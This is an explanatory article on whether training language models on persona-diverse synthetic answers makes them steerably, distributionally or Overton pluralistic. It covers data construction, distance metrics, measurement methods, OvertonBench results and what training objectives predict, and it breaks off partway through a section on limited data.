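# Does training on persona-diverse synthetic data produce pluralistic language models?

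## Persona-diverse training data and three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make language models represent the differing values of many people, whereas ordinary alignment usually aims at one answer that most people will accept. One way to attempt this is to train a model on answers written from many points of view. A developer collects personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people (their traits, country, values and history), has a language model answer the same moral and political questions in character as each persona, and trains a model on the results. These answers are called persona-conditioned synthetic data because a model wrote them in character.

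The claim that a model became more pluralistic is too vague to test, because training on persona-diverse data could have several different results. The model might express any of the personas' views when a user asks for it, give different views on different occasions, or present several views in one answer. It might also converge on a middle position that none of the personas held.

### From base model to assistant

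Every language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this phase (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties.

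At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs, and each answer is one sample.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a base model into an instruction-tuned model, one that follows requests as an assistant. Developers give the model prompts paired with example answers and train it to predict each answer token by token. They normally count only its errors on the answer and use the prompt as context.

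The next stage, preference training, uses prompts that each have two answers and a judgement of which is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Older methods train a separate model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert describes SFT as teaching mostly format, and preference training as teaching mostly style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Olmo 3's assistant models went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, so later stages may weaken or erase what a model learns from persona data at an earlier one.

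### How developers make the data

A developer first needs a pool of personas. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024), Ge, Chan and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab introduced a large-scale method for building one and used it to create a collection called PersonaHub. They showed a language model passages of web text and asked it who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For a clinical guideline on injections for children, the model proposed a paediatric nurse. Because some kinds of people leave little trace on the web, they also asked the model who would have a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this step six times. Starting from the nurse, the model proposed a child with a chronic illness, a colleague and a medical supplier. They then removed near-duplicates, defined as personas whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9, which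 left 1,015,863,523 personas.

That number is about 13 percent of the world's population, but PersonaHub is not a sample of that population. Its make-up depends on what people publish online and on which readers a model predicts for it. Personas can instead be built from official statistics. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes drawing age, gender, education, occupation, country and income from census data, so that the combinations occur as often as they do among real people, and then having a model fill in the rest of each persona. This puts the traits in realistic proportions but does not guarantee the same for opinions.

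Once the developer has a pool, they pick a question, such as who should look after an elderly parent who can no longer live alone. Suppose that in one country 70 percent of adults say the children should, at home. 20 percent say the state should, with care paid for by taxes, and 10 percent say the parent should pay for care out of savings. Both the question and the figures are invented.

The developer now prompts a model with one persona at a time, such as a 58-year-old nurse in a small town who looks after her mother, and asks for that person's answer. A hundred personas give a hundred answers to the same question. About seventy of them will name the children if the personas are representative of the country and the model writes what each person would say, but either condition can fail.

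This reverses the main use of PersonaHub, which was to vary the questions. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write a mathematics problem for each of 1.09 million personas, so a delivery driver might inspire a problem about fuel and a chemist one about reaction rates. GPT-4o wrote the solutions without a persona. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these problems and solutions scored 64.9 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

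Persona data of this sort is used in practice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's recipe, lists about 255,000 persona-based mathematics and coding examples among the 2.1 million in the SFT stage. These examples don't bear directly on moral disagreement, where the question stays fixed and the answers are supposed to differ. *Polypersona* (2025) is more relevant. It started from 200,000 PersonaHub personas, narrowed them to several thousand and used them to write synthetic survey responses.

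The developer then filters the answers, typically discarding refusals, answers in the wrong format and answers that fall out of character. Mathematics problems can be checked more strictly, and two experts who read 200 of the PersonaHub problems found 7 invalid. Moral questions have no answer key, so the filter has to apply a less strict test of whether the answer suits the persona. Removing near-duplicates is also riskier for moral questions. If seventy personas say "the children" in similar words, the repetition is evidence that this is the majority view, and removing some of those answers will flatten the 70/20/10 split before training begins.

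The last decision is whether to keep the persona text in the training prompt. If the developer keeps it, each example pairs a persona and a question with that persona's answer, so the model has a cue for which answer to give. If the developer deletes it, the same question appears a hundred times with conflicting answers. In preference training, deleting the personas produces training pairs that contradict each other. For example, the nurse's pair ranks "the children" above "the state", while another persona's pair ranks them in the opposite order.

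Training can also include the description only some of the time. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains on sequences that begin with a description of a task or a person and continue with several answers from the same source. It leaves out the description with probability 0.2. When the description is missing, errors on the first answer do not count, and the model has to infer the kind of source from earlier answers. Much of the data comes from real people, but anyone training on personas could do the same.

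### Three definitions

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The current survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), still builds on these three but applies stricter standards of evidence.

**Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully expresses a particular view or group's perspective when asked to. The developer chooses a set of attributes, such as cultures, schools of philosophy or single values. When given a question and one of these attributes, the model must produce a response that is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. A persona is a bundle of such attributes. If the answer changes when the prompt mentions a farmer, the model is reacting to the label, but it may be relying on a stereotype rather than representing farmers faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani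 therefore ask for independent evidence of what farmers think. They also want tests to include questions on which groups barely differ, because a model can fail by inventing a disagreement.

**Distributional pluralism** concerns many samples taken together: the model should give each answer as often as a stated population does. In Wu and Bodhwani's notation,

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

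where *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the population or group. The left side is the model's probability of giving *y*, and the right side is the share of people who give it. On the question about elderly parents, the target is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A near miss can still matter. Wu and Bodhwani take the same split as a hypothetical case and consider a model that answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The error is small overall, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten holds.

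**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here, the window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in a single response. Wu and Bodhwani add that the views must be ones people actually support. Otherwise a model could improve its coverage just by listing more views. For example, a response with all three positions on elderly care and three invented ones would have full coverage.

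### The population has to be named

The share of people who give an answer is meaningful only for a specified population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and leave the question open. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists some candidates (global users, local communities, domain experts, historically marginalised groups) and notes that opinion also shifts over time. The 70/20/10 split describes answers in one country, at one date, to one wording of the question, so a model that reproduces it could be badly wrong about a neighbouring country.

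This need is most obvious for distributional pluralism, but it also applies to the other definitions. For example, whether "the parent should pay" is a reasonable answer depends partly on who would agree with it, and whether a model expresses farmers' views faithfully depends on which farmers are meant.

Research often leaves the point unsettled. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works in or near the field, but only 29 met their two requirements, a recognisable pluralistic objective and an empirical human reference. Some of the 29 counted towards more than one objective or reference group, so there were 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton.

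A file of ten thousand personas looks like a population, so it is easy to forget to estimate how common each kind of person is. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that generating many different personas does not provide this estimate.

### One question, four trained models

Suppose four developers each train a model on persona-conditioned answers to the question about elderly parents, and the models behave as described below. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no persona or group. The cases are simplified, and real models will be less clear-cut.

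| Trained model | Default answer, over 100 samples | Answer when the prompt names a persona who favours state care | Pluralism achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering model | "The children", 100 times | "The state" | Steerable |
| Sampling model | "The children" 70 times, "the state" 20, "the parent" 10 | The same 70/20/10 mixture | Distributional |
| Listing model | All three views set out, every time | All three views set out | Overton |
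| Blending model | "Family, state and parent should share the burden", 100 times | The same compromise | None |

The steering model can express every view held in the country, but a user who just types the question gets only the majority view. A developer could recover the 70/20/10 split by prompting the model with personas in the right proportions, but those proportions would have to come from a survey. Guessing them is risky because the split then depends on which personas the developer writes. With one persona for each view and equal weights, each view gets a third. If the developer adds a second persona who favours state care, that view rises to half, even though opinion in the country hasn't changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this sensitivity.

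The sampling model matches the country's overall split of opinion, but it is little use to a person who wants to hear the case for state care, because it ignores the request. Even if a model did respond to personas, accurate population figures would not be enough to infer that it is steerable. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still produces the correct 50/50 split overall.

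Each sample from that model also contains just one view, so a user who asks once has a 70 percent chance of seeing only the majority view. The listing model avoids this but doesn't show how common each view is. It could add the percentages in words, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy for false balance, where a fringe view appears equal to a popular one. The answer would then describe the distribution, but the model would still give the same answer every time, while the people surveyed each gave one of three. The two aims conflict on a single prompt because a response cannot be both one view drawn at random and a list of all of them. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism and that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition.

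The blending model is the easiest to misjudge. Its answer mentions the family, the state and the parent, so a crude check for the three views might pass it as a list. But a list reports positions that different people hold, while "share the burden" is a blended stance, a fourth position that nobody in the imagined survey chose. Some readers may think it the wisest answer, and Wu and Bodhwani allow that broad agreement can be a worthwhile goal. That goal is separate from reporting people's different positions, though, and a model that reaches it may have lost every view it was trained on.

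## How the spread of views in a model is measured

Real models' answers are rarely as clear-cut as those of the four models in the elderly-care example. A model's answer might be "the children" nine times in ten and "state care" occasionally. A developer needs a number to express how far those answers are from the country's opinion, and distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism each require a different one.

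### Comparing the model's answers with people's

Suppose people still split 70/20/10 between the children, the state and the parent, while the model gives those answers 90, 8 and 2 percent of the time. The simplest measure of the difference is total variation, which adds up the gaps between the shares and halves the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The gaps are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, so total variation, which is half their sum, is 0.2. This means a fifth of the model's answers would have to change for the two splits to match. Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

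Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *M*:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{KL(P\|M) + KL(Q\|M)}{2}, \qquad KL(P\|M) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$$

For the same example, it is 0.049 with base-2 logarithms, where the maximum is 1, and 0.034 with natural logarithms. Some researchers instead report the square root, which is 0.22 in base 2. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which version they use.

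Neither measure shows whether the model is too uniform or too varied. The collision ratio does. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, start from the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

$$C(P) = \sum_y P(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(Q)}{C(P)}$$

Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Two samples from the model agree with probability 0.817, so the ratio is about 1.5, which counts as collapse. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model's answers vary more than people's do. The inverse of *C* is the effective number of choices, which is how many equally common answers would give the same chance of a match. It is 1.85 for the people and 1.22 for the model. In free text, two answers almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues replace the exact match with a similarity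 score between 0 and 1. They also prove that the gap between the model's chance of a match and people's must shrink as the model approaches the human distribution.

The next table applies the three measures to other ways a model might answer the question, always against people at 70/20/10.

| Model's answers (children / state / parent) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (base 2) | Collision ratio |
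|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.51 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.85 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| "Share the burden", every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.85 |

The 70/30/0 model has the lowest total variation in the table and a collision ratio close to 1, even though it has lost the third view. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence is slightly higher than the 90/8/2 model's, but the difference is too small for anyone to notice the missing view. The one-way measure *KL(P‖Q)* becomes infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people give. This makes the loss obvious but makes averages over many questions useless. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting an overall distance together with a separate check on rare answers.

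The 10/20/70 model has a perfect collision ratio even though it reverses the country's opinion, because the ratio depends only on how concentrated the answers are. The blending model has the same ratio as the model that always says "the children", because each gives a single answer every time. A collision ratio therefore needs to be reported with a measure of the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's.

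The last row also depends on having a scoring category for "share the burden". Most of the tests below use survey questions with fixed options. If the compromise isn't one of the options, a model that would have blended the views has to pick something else, and the results don't show the blended stance.

Many survey questions have ordered options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Total variation counts a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" the same as a move to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order by multiplying the share of answers that must move to make two distributions match by the number of steps they must move. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) rescales this distance into a score from 0 to 1 and ranks 66 countries and regions by how well the distributions stated by one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, match their answers in the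 World Values Survey. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers in the survey are spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that spreads its answers evenly will score well there regardless of what it has learned about the country.

### Where the model's distribution comes from

All of these formulas take the model's distribution as given, but there are several ways to obtain it, and they give very different results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three of them by having five models imitate demographic groups and countries on political and cultural questions, and on how likely people were to read particular books. The token-probability method reads the probability the model assigns to each option letter as its next token. The sequence method asks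 the model for thirty draws in one response, as a string of letters beginning, for example, ABBBA. The stated-percentage method asks the model to write down the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

GPT-4's average total variation from the human answers was 0.55 with token probabilities, 0.28 with sequences and 0.23 with stated percentages. Splitting the answers evenly across all options scored 0.36, so GPT-4 did much worse than an even split with the first method and clearly better with the other two. Flattening the token probabilities reduced GPT-4's total variation from 0.55 to 0.27, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.50 to 0.47.

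Sequences matched the human distribution less closely than stated percentages did, which they called the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Total variation from the human distribution was 21 percent higher with sequences than with stated percentages for GPT-4, and 44 percent higher for Anthropic's Opus. Part of this is sampling noise, since even thirty draws from the true human distribution would have an average total variation of 0.115. But noise can't explain the results of their coin experiment, in which they told a model a coin's exact bias and had it simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from that bias, while sequences and stated percentages came much closer.

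*Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that the token with the highest probability at the start of a response may not match the answer the model goes on to write, for example when the response begins with "My answer is". Many providers also return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so some answer options may have no reported probability.

Sampling the model repeatedly avoids both difficulties, and newer work finds that the gap remains. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. Over five such tasks, plain sampling had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, and none of seven reworded prompts brought it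 below 0.43. Asking for the whole distribution in one response brought it to 0.03, as did asking for a list of example draws. A model writing a list can take its earlier draws into account, but it can't see them across separate calls. This may also be why sequences did fairly well in 2024.

They then ran the usual persona method on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a set of US opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. Each of 100 personas, described by six demographic traits, answered each question once. The total variation distance between the pooled answers and the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o stated the percentages directly, without a persona. In a separate check, they put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and 57 percent of persona-question pairs gave the same answer every time. A persona with six traits stands for thousands of people who disagree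 with one another, unlike one real person, who would usually repeat their answer. Pooling one fixed answer per persona loses that disagreement.

Repeated sampling and asking for a distribution can give even more different results when a question has many possible answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination from Indianapolis produced two destinations, while a single request for a distribution produced 35. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two results was 0.61 to 0.64. The comparison shows that the methods measure different things, but not that the 35 destinations match what travellers choose.

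Liu and colleagues asked three models to predict a group's opinion and found that the top answer by stated percentages differed from the top answer by token probabilities on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions. They propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions that mostly keeps the top answer from token probabilities and the spread from stated percentages. Averaged over six models, the mixture's top answer matched the model's actual top answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for stated percentages alone. Its total variation distance from human opinion was larger, at 0.34 rather than 0.29. The mixture may be a useful estimate of public opinion, but sampling the model will not produce answers in those proportions.

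Repeated samples are the direct evidence for distributional pluralism, because the definition concerns how often the model gives each answer. Stated percentages show what the model can report about a population. Comparisons between models can be hard to interpret when the models are measured in different ways. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned ones, because stated percentages scored better for every instruction-tuned model tested. This is sensible for getting each model's best prediction, but a researcher who wants to know whether instruction tuning narrowed a model's answers would be changing the model and the measurement at the same time.

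### Whether steering reaches the group

To test whether a persona prompt makes a model more faithful to a group, Wu and Bodhwani compare its distance from the group's real answers before and after the prompt:

$$\Delta = D(\text{default}, \text{group}) - D(\text{steered}, \text{group})$$

Here *default* is the model's distribution of answers without a persona, *steered* is its distribution when prompted to answer as the group, *group* is the distribution of the group's real answers, and *D* is any distance, such as total variation. A positive value means the prompt brought the model closer to the group.

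Suppose two models both split 90/8/2 between the children, the state and the parent by default, while people under 30 split 50/40/10. The default is 0.40 away from the group. Told to answer as someone under 30, the first model moves to 60/32/8, which is 0.10 from the group, so its Δ is 0.30. The second moves to 10/85/5. That is 0.80 from its default, compared with 0.30 for the first model, so a test that measured only how far the persona moved the answers would rank the second model first. But it is now 0.45 from the group, so its Δ is −0.05. People under 30 slightly favour family care, while the model's answers in that persona favour the state paying by a wide margin.

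Some tests only check whether the steered model gives the group's most common answer. A model that always says "the children" passes for the country as a whole, although three people in ten disagree, because these tests don't measure variety within the group. Liu and colleagues used World Values Survey questions and scored each model's top answer by how close it came to the top human answer on the scale. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.80 with token probabilities and 0.81 with stated percentages. Average entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, was 0.77 for people, between 0.17 and 0.51 for the three models' token probabilities, and between 0.83 and 0.87 for their stated percentages. The top-answer scores therefore didn't reveal that the token probabilities had far too little spread and the stated percentages slightly too much.

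Errors in different groups can also cancel out in an overall distance. In the earlier example of a model that swaps two groups' preferences, total variation is 0 overall but 0.6 within each group. The collision ratio is exactly 1 both overall and within each group, so only a distance calculated separately for each group shows the swap.

A model can also be accurate about individuals without being accurate about the population, or the reverse. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a large US survey. The models predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. Huang and Lee scored the predictions with weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises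 large misses more than small ones.

Changing the layout and wording of the prompt raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, and seven of these increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Kappa can rise simply because predictions become more spread out, and in eight of the 23 comparisons the average squared error rose too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, formal survey-style prompts raised kappa on one question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but moved the overall distribution further from the real one.

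Huang and Lee also divided the variance of the predictions by the variance of the real answers, which gives a rough measure of spread on an ordered scale. This ratio can be close to the ideal of 1 even when a model predicts too few neutral answers. On whether vaccines are safe, Gemini 3 Flash had a ratio of 0.91, but it placed 63 percent of people in a single category and only 1 percent in "neither agree nor disagree", which 26 percent of respondents had chosen. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions varied too little, with a ratio of 0.26, and it predicted the neutral answer for nobody. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions varied too much, with a ratio of 1.64, partly because it predicted that 34 percent would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did.

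### Coverage and validity of a list of views

Overton pluralism concerns the views set out in one response, so the measures count views instead of comparing shares. If *O_H* is the set of views that people hold and *O_M* the set the model lists, then in the notation of Wu and Bodhwani

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

The padded list from earlier, with three real views on elderly care and three invented ones, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. A response that mentions only the children and the state has a coverage of 0.67 and a validity of 1.

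Deciding whether a sentence in the response expresses a view in the human set is difficult. A common shortcut is to have software score how similar each of the model's sentences is to each human view and match it to the most similar one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) show in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that this miscounts views in two ways. Sentences about the same question repeat its key words, which inflates the similarity of views that have little else in common, and several of the model's sentences may be matched to one human view. They mask the repeated words and accept a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold. They then remove both sentences and repeat, so that no view counts twice, and use the resulting coverage of human views as a reward in training.

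Coverage also depends on how finely the researcher divides opinion. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares generated reviews with human ones. For single aspects, meaning the topics reviewers discuss, Gemini 2.5 with persona prompts covered 98 percent of the human clusters. Coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower for every model. Mentioning cost is much easier than expressing what a certain kind of person thinks about it. These figures describe a whole set of reviews, so a model could score well without ever giving two views in one response.

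*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* collects views from free-form answers that people wrote in natural discussions. It breaks those answers into small, non-overlapping claims and checks how many the model's response covers. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A coverage score based only on neutral prompts may therefore overstate the range of views shown to users who reveal their beliefs.

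### OvertonBench

In the largest human test of coverage, people who hold each view say whether they feel represented. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States. The sample matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity and was balanced by political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 came from Model Slant, an earlier study of political bias, and 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions that people from many countries put to language models. One PRISM question is whether children should look after their parents in old age.

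For each of three questions, each participant wrote a short answer, rated responses from eight models, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it represented their own perspective, which produced 28,992 ratings.

An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group stood for one view. A model covered a view if that group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version weights each view by the size of its group. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, for a score of 0.33, but its weighted score was 0.66 because one of them was the majority view. The other seven models covered none.

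Poole-Dayan and colleagues adjusted the scores for differences in question difficulty. The judge in the last column is a language model that predicts people's ratings.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions, people | 15 political questions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
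| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The average unweighted score was 0.39, so a typical response failed to adequately represent about three in five views. Covering exactly one view per question would score 0.17. In the weighted version, covering only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that. Even if a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the scores are only 0.69 unweighted and 0.77 weighted.

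The models' ranking is less informative than their overall level. Only Gemma 3 27B differed significantly from the unweighted average on the full set of questions, and the order changes with the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and next to last on the rest.

Some of the shortfall may come from how the algorithm divides people. It found between 3 and 19 groups per political question. Participants approved of 85 percent of statements from their own group, but also of 49 percent from outside it, so some of the groups' views overlap. The cut-off of 4 is also a choice, though lowering it as far as 3.6 left the same three models on top. OvertonBench also measures coverage but not validity, so its score does not directly penalise a response for adding views that nobody holds.

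Repeating a study of this size for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the participants on the political questions. They gave it a participant's written answer and some of that person's other ratings, and it predicted the missing rating with an average error of 0.66 points. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, which is almost as good.

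The reported rank correlation between human and automated scores is 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This was calculated by replacing the human ratings for one model at a time and keeping them for the other seven, so both rankings being compared relied mostly on human ratings. Comparing the last two columns of the table directly gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Much of the difference is due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh with human raters and first with the automated judge. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge may help a developer place one new model among others that people have already rated, but the evidence for using it to rank a whole set of models is weak. The same caution applies to the scores of three later models that only the judge rated: Grok-4 (0.35), GPT-5.1 (0.33) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.19).

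Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with political neutrality, using Model Slant's ratings of how far responses leaned towards one US party. Across the seven models in both studies, those with more neutral responses tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The link is plausible, though, because a cautious centrist answer can seem fair to both parties while leaving people on every side feeling that their view is missing. The blending model's "share the burden" is such an answer, and a developer who tested only for neutrality could mistake it for pluralism.

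## What the training objectives predict

A developer who trains on personas' answers could end up with any of the four models in the elderly-care example. Which one depends partly on the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. The simplest case to analyse is an ideal learner, a model that has unlimited data, can represent any distribution of answers and always reaches the best value of its objective. No real model is like this, but if an objective would make even an ideal learner lose the minority views, more data will not restore them.

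### Fine-tuning with the persona in the prompt

In SFT, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer. If the training answers to a prompt follow a distribution *P* and the model's answers follow *Q*, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) = H(P) + KL(P\|Q).$$

*H(P)* is the entropy of the training answers, which doesn't depend on the model. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the Jensen-Shannon formula. It is never negative and is zero only when *Q* equals *P*, so the ideal learner reproduces the training distribution.

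When the developer keeps the persona text, each combination of persona and question is a separate prompt, and the total penalty is a weighted sum with one term for each prompt. The ideal learner can minimise each term independently. If the nurse persona chose "the children" in 80 percent of her training answers, the model will do the same when prompted with her description, whatever the other personas chose. The model is therefore steerable, as long as the training answers were faithful to the people described.

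The penalty doesn't depend on the model's default answer, because this training data never includes a question without a persona. Two models that reproduce every persona perfectly receive equal penalties, even if one splits 70/20/10 by default and the other always answers "share the burden". A real model's default will depend on its earlier training and on how it generalises from prompts with personas to prompts without them. The developer can train the default directly by deleting the persona from some of the examples, so that the model also sees the question alone. *Spectrum Tuning* omits some descriptions, but this doesn't train the default, because errors on the first answer then don't count.

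### Fine-tuning with the persona deleted

Suppose the developer deletes every persona. All hundred examples now share one prompt, and their answers follow the weighted mixture

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z w_z\,P(y \mid x, z),$$

where *z* is a persona and *w<sub>z</sub>* is its share of the training examples. The ideal learner reproduces this mixture, so it answers 70/20/10 and behaves like the sampling model. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's opinion as the same kind of sum, taken over non-overlapping groups and weighted by each group's share of the population. The trained model therefore matches the population if both the weights and the groups' answers are right, or if the errors happen to cancel.

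SFT penalises a model for answering contradictory examples with a compromise. Nobody in the training data said "share the burden", so any probability the model gives to that answer is taken from the answers people did give. With natural logarithms, the average penalty for the 70/20/10 model is 0.80. The penalty is 5.41 for a model that gives the compromise 99 percent of the time and splits the remaining 1 percent 70/20/10, and it is infinite for the blending model, which always gives the compromise.

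Averaging occurs in models that are too simple for their data. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two equal peaks. Under the same objective as SFT, the best curve is centred midway between the peaks, where there may be almost no data. A language model isn't restricted this way because it gives a separate probability to every possible next token.

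Each complete answer will contain only one of the three views. Once the model has sampled the opening "The children", it continues as the training answers with that opening did. A neutral opening such as "I think" could still lead to any of the three.

However, views missing from the persona pool disappear. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when a simplified model made of several bell curves is trained on data from only some of them, the optimum gives the others no weight. So if no persona in the pool would have the parent pay, the ideal learner never gives that answer, even if the base model gave it 10 percent of the time. The link between people and views also disappears. The data would look the same if every rural persona had swapped answers with an equally common urban one, so any ability to answer as a farmer has to come from earlier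 training.

### How sampling can hide the mixture

Users may not see the mixture the model learned, because software often adjusts the probabilities before it draws a token. It usually does this with a temperature setting, *t*, raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For a one-token answer, this turns the 70/20/10 mixture into the following percentages.

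| Temperature | Children | State | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 28 | 20 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Close to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, a perfectly trained sampling model looks almost exactly like the collapsed 90/8/2 model. At a temperature close to 0, it gives the same default answer as the steering model. A test at low temperature therefore can't show whether training or the sampling software removed the minority views.

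For longer answers, the software applies the temperature one token at a time, so a low temperature doesn't always select the most common view. Suppose the seventy answers in favour of the children are split equally among four different first words, while all twenty answers in favour of the state begin with the same word. That word is then the most likely to come first, at 20 percent against 17.5 percent for each of the other four. At a temperature close to 0, the model will argue for state care every time.

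### What limited data does

Real developers fine-tune on a limited sample, and two runs on different samples produce different models. Skobelev and colleagues derive the average effect on the collision ratio, *R*. For a single next token,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(P)}\Big[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q) + \|b\|^2 + 2\sum_y P(y)\,b(y)\Big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[Q] - P.$$

The first term in the brackets is variance, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. The second is the square of the bias, *b*, which is the difference between the average model and the target. Neither term can be negative, so both raise the ratio towards collapse. The last term, called alignment, is positive when the bias favours answers that are already common and negative when it favours rare ones.

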